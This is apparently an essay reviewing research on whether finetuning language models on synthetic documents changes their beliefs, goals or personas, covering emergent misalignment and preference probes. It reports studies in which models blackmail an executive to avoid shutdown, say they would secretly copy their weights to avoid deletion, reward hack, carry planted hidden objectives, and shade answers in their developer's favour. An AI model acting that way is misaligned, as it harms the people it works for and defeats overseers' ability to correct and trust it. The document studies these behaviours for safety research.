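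The choice of tool also does not determine whether an edit concerns a fact or a value. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, using a phrase that describes an action in place of the subject's name. The same arithmetic that makes a model place a tower in Paris can also make it call an act wrong. Whether the model would then avoid the act is a separate question, which would be hard to test in GPT-2 XL because it only continues text. The location studies checked other facts and wordings, but not preferences.

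### Documents from a different world

Synthetic document finetuning edits a fact by training the model on generated documents, without trying to find the fact inside the model. In the version that *Believe It or Not* used, researchers first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the false claim is true, such as one where bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model then listed kinds of documents that such a world would contain, generated ideas for specific ones, wrote them and revised them. The researchers made 40,000 documents for each claim, averaging about 500 tokens, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then trained the target model to predict this text, much as in pretraining.

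A model could learn to predict one repeated sentence by memorising it, but to predict thousands of recipes, textbooks and news stories that state the same claim, it presumably helps to have absorbed the claim itself. Models trained on the same number of less varied documents still gave the intended answers to direct questions but used the claim less in indirect reasoning. Stating the claim clearly and never contradicting it also mattered, while attributing the documents to well-known institutions made little difference.

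### Measuring belief depth

*Believe It or Not* compared this method with prompting and with AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, on 24 false claims, mostly in the model Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from invented news dated after the model's training data ended, to invented earlier events, to subtle technical errors (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane), to egregious errors (gravity follows an inverse cube law). Prompting used the most effective of 20 system prompts. For AlphaEdit, the researchers split each claim's description into single-sentence edits.

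The researchers call the extent to which an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge its belief depth, and they measured it in three ways.

**Generality** is whether the model uses the claim when nobody has asked about it. A model trained on the cake claim might have to write code for a smart oven, describe a bakery's safety rules, or estimate its equipment budget. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well, although egregious claims were less likely to affect practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed, even with many more rewordings of each claim. The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it was designed for short associations and the claims were long stories.

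**Robustness** is whether the model maintains the claim when challenged. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught." They also asked it to find the error in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim. Models trained on documents usually maintained all but the least plausible claims, and often argued back. Letting Qwen3-32B, which was also tested, reason for up to about 1,200 tokens made almost no difference, and it changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

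**Internal representation** is whether the claim looks true in the model's activations. After either prompting or document training, a standard truth probe trained on general knowledge classed most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter test used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted and another 20 left alone. The researchers trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each. The probe classed most of the false claims as false, but it classed all the invented recent news and three of the five invented earlier events as true, so a linear probe, at least, could not tell those from real knowledge.

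Document training worked least well on claims that contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as the mistake when asked to criticise a text. The original model's estimate of how likely a claim was to be true predicted much of the variation in success ($r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures). Larger models adopted the claims at least as well as smaller ones, but these models dated from 2025 or earlier, and it is uncertain whether far more capable models would adopt them too.

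The study didn't measure preferences before and after the edit, and it didn't test normative beliefs. It did find a side effect that could distort such measurements. Without the web pages and some other precautions, models brought up the implanted subject when answering barely related questions. When asked what they had recently been trained on, they named that subject about equally often whether the question said the information was true or false. A model that keeps mentioning cakes could seem to have become fond of them, even if the subject only comes to mind more easily.

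### Believing, reciting, pretending and pleasing

A model that says cakes bake at 450°F after training may believe it, or may just have a habit of producing that sentence. It may also be playing along while still representing the claim as false. Or it may want to please, and give the answer it thinks its user or developers would like. In that last case, the training may have changed what the model believes about people's wishes rather than what it believes about cakes.

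Different depth tests help with different alternatives:

| If the model passes this test | Reciting a sentence | Playing along | Pleasing the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the claim in code or estimates | unlikely | possible | possible |
| Keeps it when told to answer from first principles | possible | unlikely | unlikely |
| Defends it against a critic for four turns | less likely | unlikely | unlikely |
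| Passes a standard truth probe | less likely | possible | possible |
| Passes the stricter probe | less likely | less likely | less likely |

A model that had only memorised a sentence wouldn't put the right number into an oven's code, but a model playing a role could easily do so. The standard probe doesn't rule out role-playing either, because prompted models passed it and then abandoned the claim under pressure.

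*Believe It or Not* also tested pretence directly. Llama did well on simple questions when the prompt told it to pretend the claim was true, but its score fell when it also had to scrutinise its reasoning. The researchers also trained it on chats that began with an instruction to pretend, and it stopped going along with the claim once they removed the instruction. Labelling documents as false had much less effect, and weakened only the egregious claims. *Social Priors* (2026) cites another study in which models adopted claims that their training documents marked as false. So training a model on a false story can change its beliefs even if the story comes with a warning, while training it to act out the story may not.

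If the model pushes back, that is good evidence that it isn't trying to please the person in the conversation, who plainly wants it to give in. It's weaker evidence that the model isn't trying to please the developers who chose the training documents. A claim that could hurt someone is a harder test. Suppose the documents say that a poisonous cleaning fluid is safe to drink, and a user is about to drink some. A model that cares about the user and is only pretending to believe the documents has a strong reason to stop pretending. But a model that recommends the fluid may either believe it is safe or have stopped caring about the user, so the test works only if the training didn't change how much the model cares. Measuring preferences before and after training is therefore useful even when studying only beliefs.

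### Belief-like tendencies

Some researchers think that language models have no crisp beliefs, only tendencies to act as if they believed things. The gravity example fits this view, since no single $B'$ explains both how the model solved physics problems and how it criticised the text. The same problem arises for beliefs that weren't implanted. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, checking whether training has implanted a belief is essentially the same task as checking whether an ordinary model holds one, and how sensitive a belief is to context probably depends more on its content than on where it came from.

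We can still compare edits by how many situations a single $B'$ covers. For the more plausible claims in *Believe It or Not*, it covers most of the situations tested, and I think it's reasonable to call that a change of belief. For the inverse cube law, it covers much less.

Even testing a model's current behaviour broadly may not tell us how it will learn. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) added documents to a model's training that presented reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored, as acceptable. The model then described reward hacking favourably, but when later training taught it to reward hack, it still became misaligned in other ways. Giving it a similar message during that later training prevented this. The documents steered later learning predictably when they created new associations, but not when they had to override old ones. The old association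 seems to have kept influencing how the model learned after its answers had changed. Whether something is acceptable is partly a question of values, so edits to plain facts, such as oven temperatures, may behave differently.

### Consequences that should follow

A new belief ought to change the beliefs that depend on it. Suppose training raises the probability of a claim $R$ and leaves the connection between $R$ and some consequence $B$ as it was. Then

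$$\Delta P(B) = \Delta P(R)\,\big[P(B \mid R) - P(B \mid \text{not } R)\big]$$

If $R$ rises by 0.5 and makes $B$ more likely by 0.4, then $B$ should rise by 0.2.

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* looked for such changes in two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, after finetuning them on synthetic documents about cakes, the supposed discovery of a new dwarf planet called MakeMake II, and mathematics whose results depend on where you are. A probe then estimated how true various statements seemed to the model. Its direction $w$ was the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, and its estimate for a statement with activations $h$ was $\sigma(w \cdot h)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The statements included 20 likely consequences of each claim and their negations.

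| Claim and model | Change in the claim | Change in its consequences | Change in their negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes, 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Cakes, 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet, 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet, 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics, 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Mathematics, 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

In the 3B model, the consequences of the cake claim rose by about half as much as the claim itself, which is believable. In the 8B model they hardly moved. This could mean that the larger model had learned the claim without working out what it implied, or that it saw less connection between the two. (The smaller model also changed its estimates of unrelated statements, so part of its apparent reasoning may have been indiscriminate.)

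The results for negations are more worrying. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, so if one rises, the other should fall by the same amount. In the 8B model, both fell after the cake training. In the 3B model, before any training, the probe's average was 0.82 for the dwarf planet's consequences and 0.38 for their negations, which adds up to 1.20. Either the probe's numbers aren't probabilities, or the model's beliefs were already inconsistent.

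Training on false claims also made the 8B model distinguish less sharply between true and false statements in general. Its average estimate was 0.88 higher for obviously true statements than for obviously false ones before this training, and 0.67 to 0.78 higher afterward. Training on ordinary conversations didn't reduce this gap, but training on correct mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so falsehood may not be the only cause. The study didn't examine preferences.

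Training a model on stated opinions can also change its answers on other topics. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations and found that the effect of this training weakened as questions moved further from politics, though it still influenced results on a test of gender bias. Political opinions combine beliefs with values, so a change in either could have caused the effect.

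### False facts in the prompt

Synthetic documents require a new training run for each claim. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would believe whatever its prompt supplied. In the training described earlier, they put each fact in a marked section of the prompt, before its document. Trained on 100 facts instead of 10,000, Qwen3-8B still acted on unseen facts without citing the prompt in 65% of answers to simple questions. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on unseen facts about 90% of the time, but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time, which looks more like following an instruction than believing a fact.

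Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the 8B model for using facts without revealing their source. This raised its scores, but they acknowledge that it could teach a model to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the facts any more than before. This makes their readout of the activations especially useful. It counts how many of the ten words that the activations most strongly suggest are words like "false" and "wrong". Just after reading a false fact, the original model averaged 0.534 such words, compared with 0.007 after a true one. With document training the figures were 0.013 and 0.010, so the model no longer seemed to distinguish the two. That makes it less likely that the model was playing along, but it doesn't show that the belief is as firm as ordinary knowledge, since the model kept to the false fact through two rebuttals in only 47% of conversations, or 55% with the extra rewards.

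Teaching a model one falsehood can make it more willing to believe others. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things they had invented, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The original model gave these things an average probability of 0.008. Models trained on documents about a single false fact gave them 0.343, and the model trained to believe its prompt gave them 0.116. All the models remained confident about real things. A $B'$ that changed only the intended fact would not capture this effect.

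The same study contains a rare result that bears on goals. In a simulated office, the model works as an email assistant called Alex and discovers that an executive named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The original Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed Kyle in 121 of 240 runs. After the document training and the rewards for hiding the source of facts, it did so in 33 of 240, though neither stage targeted blackmail. The model might have come to care less about staying in operation or more about Kyle. It might also have changed its view of the situation or become worse at carrying out blackmail. Sutradhar and Roger weren't trying to separate these explanations, and the blackmail rate alone isn't enough to do so.

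They also tried giving the model a goal of putting practical results above ethical concerns. The model blackmailed in 11 of 60 runs with no goal and in 23 of 60 when the system prompt instructed it to pursue this one. When the marked section instead stated that this was Alex's main goal, the model blackmailed in 14 of 60 runs, close to the rate with no goal. These samples are small, but they suggest that a model can be told that it has a goal without adopting it.

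## Can teaching a model facts change its goals?

Stating a goal as a fact in the prompt had little effect on Sutradhar and Roger's email assistant, but training a model on statements about AI systems can have a larger effect. Suppose a developer finetunes a model on thousands of articles reporting that AI assistants secretly copy themselves to another computer when someone plans to replace them. These articles make a claim about the world, as the recipes that gave 450°F for cakes did, but the model is also an AI assistant, so it may start copying itself.

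### Three explanations

The model may have a new belief but the same goals. For example, it may always have wanted to behave as people expect an assistant to, and the articles changed its view of what they expect. Alternatively, the description may have become a goal, so that the model now values self-copying for its own sake. Or the articles may have changed the model's persona, the character it enacts, which by default is a helpful assistant. Its training data contained many stories about scheming machines, and if the model took on such a character, it would presumably acquire that character's opinions and habits too.

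| | New belief, old goals | Description became a goal | New persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns that the articles were false | stops copying itself | continues | depends on the character |
| People say they don't want it to copy itself | stops | continues | depends on the character |
| Its answers on unrelated subjects | no change | no change | change |

A language model fresh from pretraining only predicts text, so its beliefs about how AI assistants behave determine how it behaves as one. If it is writing an assistant's next line and gives a 60% chance that the assistant copies itself, the assistant it writes will do so 60% of the time. Changing that belief changes the behaviour without involving any goal, whereas the coffee agent's beliefs affected its behaviour only in combination with its values. The belief is also unlikely to turn out wrong, because the model's own output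 makes it true.

### Training on stories about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four language models, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained the first on ordinary web text and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus millions of generated documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI system faced a difficult choice. In one model's documents the AI took the aligned option, such as accepting shutdown, and in the other's it took the misaligned option. The researchers then gave each model the role of an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of situations. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

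| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with little about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations the documents didn't cover. Tice and colleagues say their test measures how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave, so a change in belief is enough to explain these results. The documents also explained why the AI had rejected the other option, so the models may have learned arguments as well as expectations.

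All four models then received the same chatbot training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on text about misaligned AI now also did better than the ordinary one, which we wouldn't expect from a simple self-fulfilling prophecy.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to repeat this with a larger model, similar to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents, another on the same number of misaligned ones and a third on neither. They then trained all three to solve reasoning problems, with no safety training. On the questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps between their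 scores than in that paper. On most other conversational tests, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. On tests where the models carried out tasks as agents, all three had similar average scores.

Documents about misaligned AI did not do the harm that would be expected if models simply imitated the AI they read about. The researchers suggest that documents about either aligned or misaligned AI made alignment a more prominent subject for the model, which may have helped it learn good conduct later. They also acknowledge that there may have been too few documents.

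Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to teach a more specific value, compassion towards animals. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 3,000 documents built around the claim that helpful, honest and harmless AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. The documents contained no statement that the model ought to care about animals. After this training, the model scored 77% on a test of compassion towards animals, compared with 40% after training on questions with compassionate answers. The documents provided about 27 times as much text, so this doesn't show that they are the better method. Their advantage disappeared after the model trained on 5,000 unrelated examples of following instructions.

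These documents also reported that organisations do better work when they consider animal welfare, so a model that cared only about efficiency could still give compassionate answers. Its answers about a farm where kindness to animals plainly costs money would help show whether training had given it a new value.

Developers also train models on constitutions, documents that set out the character they want a model to have. Anthropic does this with its model Claude. Jose and Stastny describe an experiment by Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) that combined synthetic documents with training on conversations based on a constitution. Adding the documents did not improve alignment, and models trained with them misbehaved more in certain contexts.

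### A taught fact and a trained goal

A two-stage experiment gives clearer evidence of how taught facts can guide a model's behavior. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set out to build a model with a hidden goal so they could test methods for discovering such goals. They first trained it on documents about invented flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws, and it also began exploiting others that were described only in the documents.

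The first stage taught the model what reward models score highly but gave it no reason to seek high scores. The second gave it that tendency without demonstrating the remaining flaws, so the model needed both stages to exploit them. The documents seem to have changed $B$ in $D(B, U)$, and the later training $U$, which is about as close as work on language models has come to editing the two separately. A sceptic could say that the model had only learned to do whatever the documents associated with reward models. A good test would be to teach it that developers had fixed the chocolate flaw, since a model that wanted high scores should then leave the chocolate out.

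An experiment by Jose and Stastny is similar but fits a different explanation. They trained a model on about 19,000 documents describing reward-hacking AI systems as consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. The documents alone did little to the model's answers to ethical questions. After it learned to reward hack on coding problems, however, its answers became much more consequentialist. Reward hacking without the documents didn't have the same effect. Nothing in the coding problems rewarded consequentialism, so the model seems to have become the kind of system the documents described, rather than adopting consequentialism as a means to higher scores. Jose and Stastny cite a related result from *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), in which documents linked certain cheese preferences with pro-American values, and training a model on the preferences then brought out the values.

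### Facts with moral consequences

A new fact can also be relevant to values a model already has. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 documents reporting a 2027 finding by a research consortium that 11 advanced AI systems were moral persons, whose interests others ought to consider. The trained model scored highly on the belief tests from *Believe It or Not*. When asked about an AI that had stolen bitcoin from its user as payment for degrading work, it took the AI's side in 38% of answers, while the original model almost never did.

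In a simulated interview about AI welfare, the trained model called itself a moral person, although it wasn't one of the 11 systems. In one conversation it said it would secretly copy its weights to another server to avoid deletion, but it considered it illegitimate to disable its own shutdown. A new belief could explain all this, because a model that already objected to destroying moral persons has a reason to object to its own deletion once it believes it is one.

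But in five workplace scenarios where the same belief should also have mattered, including some in which the model faced shutdown, it behaved much like the original model. Perhaps it didn't recall the fact, since it rarely raised the subject without a cue such as the year 2027. What a model says in an interview that it would do may also differ from what it does.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found a similar limit. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses changed how favourably models answered direct questions on those subjects, but not what they did in practical tasks. The political conversations in the same study did affect a practical task, and the study concludes that stated preferences carry over into action more readily than implanted facts. However, the two kinds of training also differed in format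 and subject, either of which could explain the result.

Training on large amounts of factual text can change how a model treats people. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) compares two copies of Qwen3-8B, one trained on political articles from Wikipedia and the other on matching articles from Grokipedia. In debates, the first copy adopted the views of left-wing users more often than those of right-wing users, by 13.1 percentage points. The second copy adopted the views of right-wing users more often, by 1.2 points. Encyclopedia articles reflect choices about which facts to include and how to present them, so this training may have conveyed values as well as facts.

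### Emergent misalignment

The largest side effects come from training on data that isn't about AI systems. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not mention them. The model then gave malicious or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) puts the rate at roughly 20% of answers, and at about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course.

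A change of persona would explain both results. Suppose a well-meaning assistant leaves an undisclosed flaw in 10% of its programs and a malicious one in 50%. Suppose also that the odds start at 1,000 to 1 that the model is playing the well-meaning assistant. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of the malicious assistant by five, so after five programs they are 3,125 to 1,000, or about three to one, in favor of the malicious one. If the user had asked for flawed code for a security course, both assistants would write it, so the odds wouldn't change. Finetuning doesn't literally perform this calculation, but it may have a similar effect.

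Training on harmless facts can have a similar effect. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give outdated names for birds, and it began to act as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for instance by naming the telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, they trained a model on 90 biographical details that fit Adolf Hitler, each harmless on its own, such as a liking for Wagner. The model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned.

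*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the bird result in one place as a nineteenth-century persona and in another as a belief that the model is in the nineteenth century. The telegraph answer fits both descriptions. Asking the model for its opinions would be a better test, because an assistant that only had the date wrong would still support votes for women, while a typical Victorian character might not.

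### False answers that the model doesn't believe

Harmless false statements can also cause broad misalignment. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted by how wrong they were. For example, it is mildly wrong to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid, and among the worst errors was that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. When the training data was about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. The training hardly changed the model's general ability.

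In a second experiment, each model learned one of 12 false claims for which the original model strongly preferred the truth. To produce one set of training answers, the researchers instructed a model to assert the claim and never admit that it was false. To produce the other set, they gave the model a coherent story about a world in which the claim was true. They removed the instructions and the story before training, leaving only questions and answers. For 11 of the 12 claims, training on the story-based answers caused less misalignment.

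The trained models all asserted their false claims, but they differed in how true the original fact still scored on a truth probe. Among models trained on the instructed answers, misalignment rose with this surviving belief (a correlation of 0.96, excluding an unusual case about Pluto). An edit that fails to convince a model may instead teach it to be an assistant that says things it doesn't believe, and that change in character may spread to its other behavior.

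The results of the two experiments aren't fully consistent, though. In the second, models were more misaligned when the probe still separated the truth from the false claim. In the first, the probe separated them less well as the training answers became more wrong, yet misalignment rose. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that the models' multiple-choice answers still favoured the truth, but it's unclear which measure better captures what a model believes. They also didn't test synthetic documents, which might implant the claims more deeply and so cause less misalignment.

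### From values to facts

Training on values can change factual answers too. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) finetuned GPT-4.1 on right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers to 200 economics questions. The answers were dry and factually defensible. Right-leaning training moved the model to the right on crime and the environment, and even made it prefer turning right at a fork in the road. When asked about the work of Charles Murray, one right-leaning model asserted that genes explain most of the gap between Black and white people's IQ scores, a pseudoscientific claim that the original model had dismissed. Yet scores on a test of school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

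Economics answers contain facts as well as values, so this training didn't change values alone. In another experiment from the same study, which is easier to interpret, Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine, keeping the content the same. Training on the rewritten answers made the model more credulous even about history, by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, while training on the plain answers made it slightly less credulous. Since both sets taught the same facts, the difference must have come from the style. A good explanation is that the model adopted the persona of a wellness writer.

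A model can give different answers without holding different beliefs. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, and mentioned that the user was considering investing in a particular AI company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly didn't disclose this influence. The models might have taken the question to be partly about the company. The researchers found that this explained all of the bias in Google's Gemini, but not in Claude.

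A model whose values have changed could therefore give new factual answers while its beliefs stay the same. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a test that could help detect this. The researchers asked a model 100 times how many black spots there are on all the world's giraffes and took the median answer. They then added a note saying that an irrelevant event depended on whether the model's answer was above or below the median. If the event were a donation to charity, a model that cared about the charity might shift its estimate. Researchers could run the test before and after training on values. A new bias would suggest that values are distorting the answer if it appears only with the note, but would be better evidence of a changed belief if it appears without the note.

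### Is persona a third variable?

Many of these results would make sense if the model's character set its beliefs and goals together:

$$\text{behaviour} = D(B_c, U_c)$$

Here $c$ is the character, and $B_c$ and $U_c$ are its beliefs and preferences. An edit that replaced $c$ would change both $B_c$ and $U_c$, so it wouldn't be clean, just as an edit to a besire wouldn't be. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) applied a similar idea to factual answers. Finetuning models on truthful answers to some kinds of question made them more truthful about other kinds, even though the training taught them no facts relevant to those. On this account, the models already knew many of the answers, and training made them play a truthful character.

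The strongest evidence for this view comes from interventions on activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests a small set of directions that were present in the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful finetuning. Removing these directions throughout finetuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to the original model's activations, without finetuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. The same directions were involved in four unrelated areas of training.

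Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against explaining emergent misalignment by a general evil persona. Before finetuning, they measured how far the model's activations for each test question were from the average for the training questions. After finetuning, the closest questions got the most harmful answers (the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73). When they instead told the original model to be evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08, although it varied greatly between models. They also rewrote some of the training data, turning advice into code or code into advice without changing its content. This cut misalignment by about half on average, which would be surprising if content alone determined the persona.

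Attempts to predict a persona's other traits have had mixed success. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, expected a model trained to support coastal American sports teams to become more liberal and one trained to support Southern teams to become more conservative. Both models' political answers changed, but usually in similar ways and with no clear lean. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured persona traits such as dishonesty in their training data, but these measurements didn't predict which way of writing the false answers would cause more misalignment.

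These findings count against the idea that finetuning turns a good assistant into an evil one in every context. They don't rule out personas that depend on context, where a model plays the harmful character mainly when a question resembles its training. That idea is harder to test, because almost any pattern of behaviour could fit some character in some context. Finetuning might also weaken earlier safety training, letting old tendencies return. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* notes that behaviour alone can't distinguish this from strengthening a particular persona, though activations can. Weakened safety training can't explain everything, since good conduct spreads too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements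 well beyond the areas they had trained.

Even a change of persona could count as a belief edit if we say that the network always aims to produce what its current character would say, and that training changes only its belief about which character that is. On this description, the character's goals change but the network's do not. For safety, the character's goals matter more, because they determine what the system does.

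Researchers could learn more by asking an edited model to play other characters. If training has given the model a general belief that cakes bake at 450°F, it should use that temperature whether it plays a French baker or an Australian engineer. If it uses that temperature only as the assistant, training changed the assistant's persona rather than the model's general beliefs. The same test works for preferences, some of which may also have internal representations that several personas share.

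## Do language models represent preferences separately from facts?

If several personas share an internal representation of preference, researchers should be able to find it by measuring what a model prefers and then looking for activations that vary with those preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured preferences by showing 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asking which they preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

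### Fitting a scale to choices

A model may prefer one outcome when the question mentions it first and the other when the order changes. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They assumed that the utility of an outcome $x$ varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, and that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at the time. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

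$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma(x)^2+\sigma(y)^2}}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Fitting the scale involves searching for the means and standard deviations that best match the recorded choices.

Suppose a model prefers writing a story to summarising a report 76% of the time, and prefers summarising the report to alphabetising a list 76% of the time. If every standard deviation is 1, both gaps between the means are 1, because $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$ is 0.76. The gap between the story and the list is then 2, so the model should choose the story over the list about 92% of the time. If it chooses the story only half the time, no single scale describes its choices well. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices fit a single scale better. In the largest, the chance of finding a cycle, where a model prefers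 A to B, B to C and C to A, was below 1%.

An outcome can rank high on this scale without being pursued for its own sake. For the more capable models, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the expected utility over the individual candidates. News that changed a model's prediction of who would be nominated could change that utility, even if the utility of each candidate stayed the same. These models also valued some situations as steps towards others, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities of getting from one to the other unrealistic. The utilities therefore depend partly on beliefs about what leads to what, so editing a belief could move an outcome up or down the scale.

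Saying which outcome is better is also different from acting on that judgment. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetising, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, even if the answer would help.

### A preference vector

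Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, also used choices between tasks that the model then had to complete. Their 6,000 tasks included everyday requests, competition mathematics and requests for harmful advice. After fitting a utility to each task, they recorded the activations of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B at the end of the task's prompt and trained a linear probe to predict the utility:

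$$\hat{\mu} = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $b$ is a constant, and $w$ is a list of learned weights that the researchers call the preference vector. The probe's predictions on tasks it had not seen correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training and tested on it, the correlations were 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen.

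These figures alone don't show that the probe reads a preference. If a model usually dislikes harmful requests and likes fiction, a probe could predict its choices from the subject of each task alone. As a baseline, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the same utilities from the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a passage into a list of numbers summarising its content. This probe did worse than the probes trained on Gemma's and Qwen's own activations, especially on topics left out of training. The baseline may also capture some evaluation, since it was trained to predict the utilities.

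A better test keeps the task the same and changes what the model prefers. The researchers gave the models ten-sentence biographies to adopt and changed one sentence, so that the character was either fascinated or bored by some subject. Among 50 tasks, the probe's score rose the most for the task about that subject in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

They also gave Gemma an evil persona, a man who takes pleasure in suffering and finds constructive work disgusting. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, inserted a reply fulfilling each request, and recorded the probe's score at the end of the reply. The table gives the average score for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones.

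| | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The text encoder also received the persona's description, so its probe should have reversed too if the description alone were enough to reverse the scores. A different persona, which claims to have an inner life, reduced Gemma's gap without reversing it. These results are good evidence that the vector follows the preferences of whichever character the model is playing. However, the evil persona only narrowed the gap, rather than reversing it, when the researchers used Qwen or read the probe at the end of the request instead of the reply.

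### How much do personas share?

Gilg and colleagues measured Gemma's utilities under six prompted personas, including a mathematician, a contrarian and a slacker. A probe trained only on the assistant's choices predicted all six personas' utilities better than the assistant's own utilities did, which suggests that it doesn't simply predict what the assistant would like. For example, the evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's utilities but +0.24 with the probe's predictions. Predictions still leaned towards the persona that supplied the training data, so the personas only partly share a representation of preferences.

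Whether a probe works across personas may also depend on how the persona was created. In Llama 3.1 8B, the assistant's probe beat the same baseline on characters that other researchers had finetuned into the weights. But when Gilg and colleagues finetuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist, the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of +0.05 with the assistant's. They suggest that a smaller model might compress preferences into a shared representation while a larger one keeps them separate. The sadist result suggests that editing one preference vector might not change every persona.

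### Moving a choice with the vector

To test whether the vector affects choices, the researchers added it to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from those for the other's. Each change was 6% of the usual size of Gemma's activations at layer 23. The chance of choosing a task rose from about 1% when they subtracted the vector to about 99% when they added it. A random vector of the same size had no effect, so the result probably wasn't due to the size of the change alone. The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, but a swing this large doesn't depend much on the exact limit.

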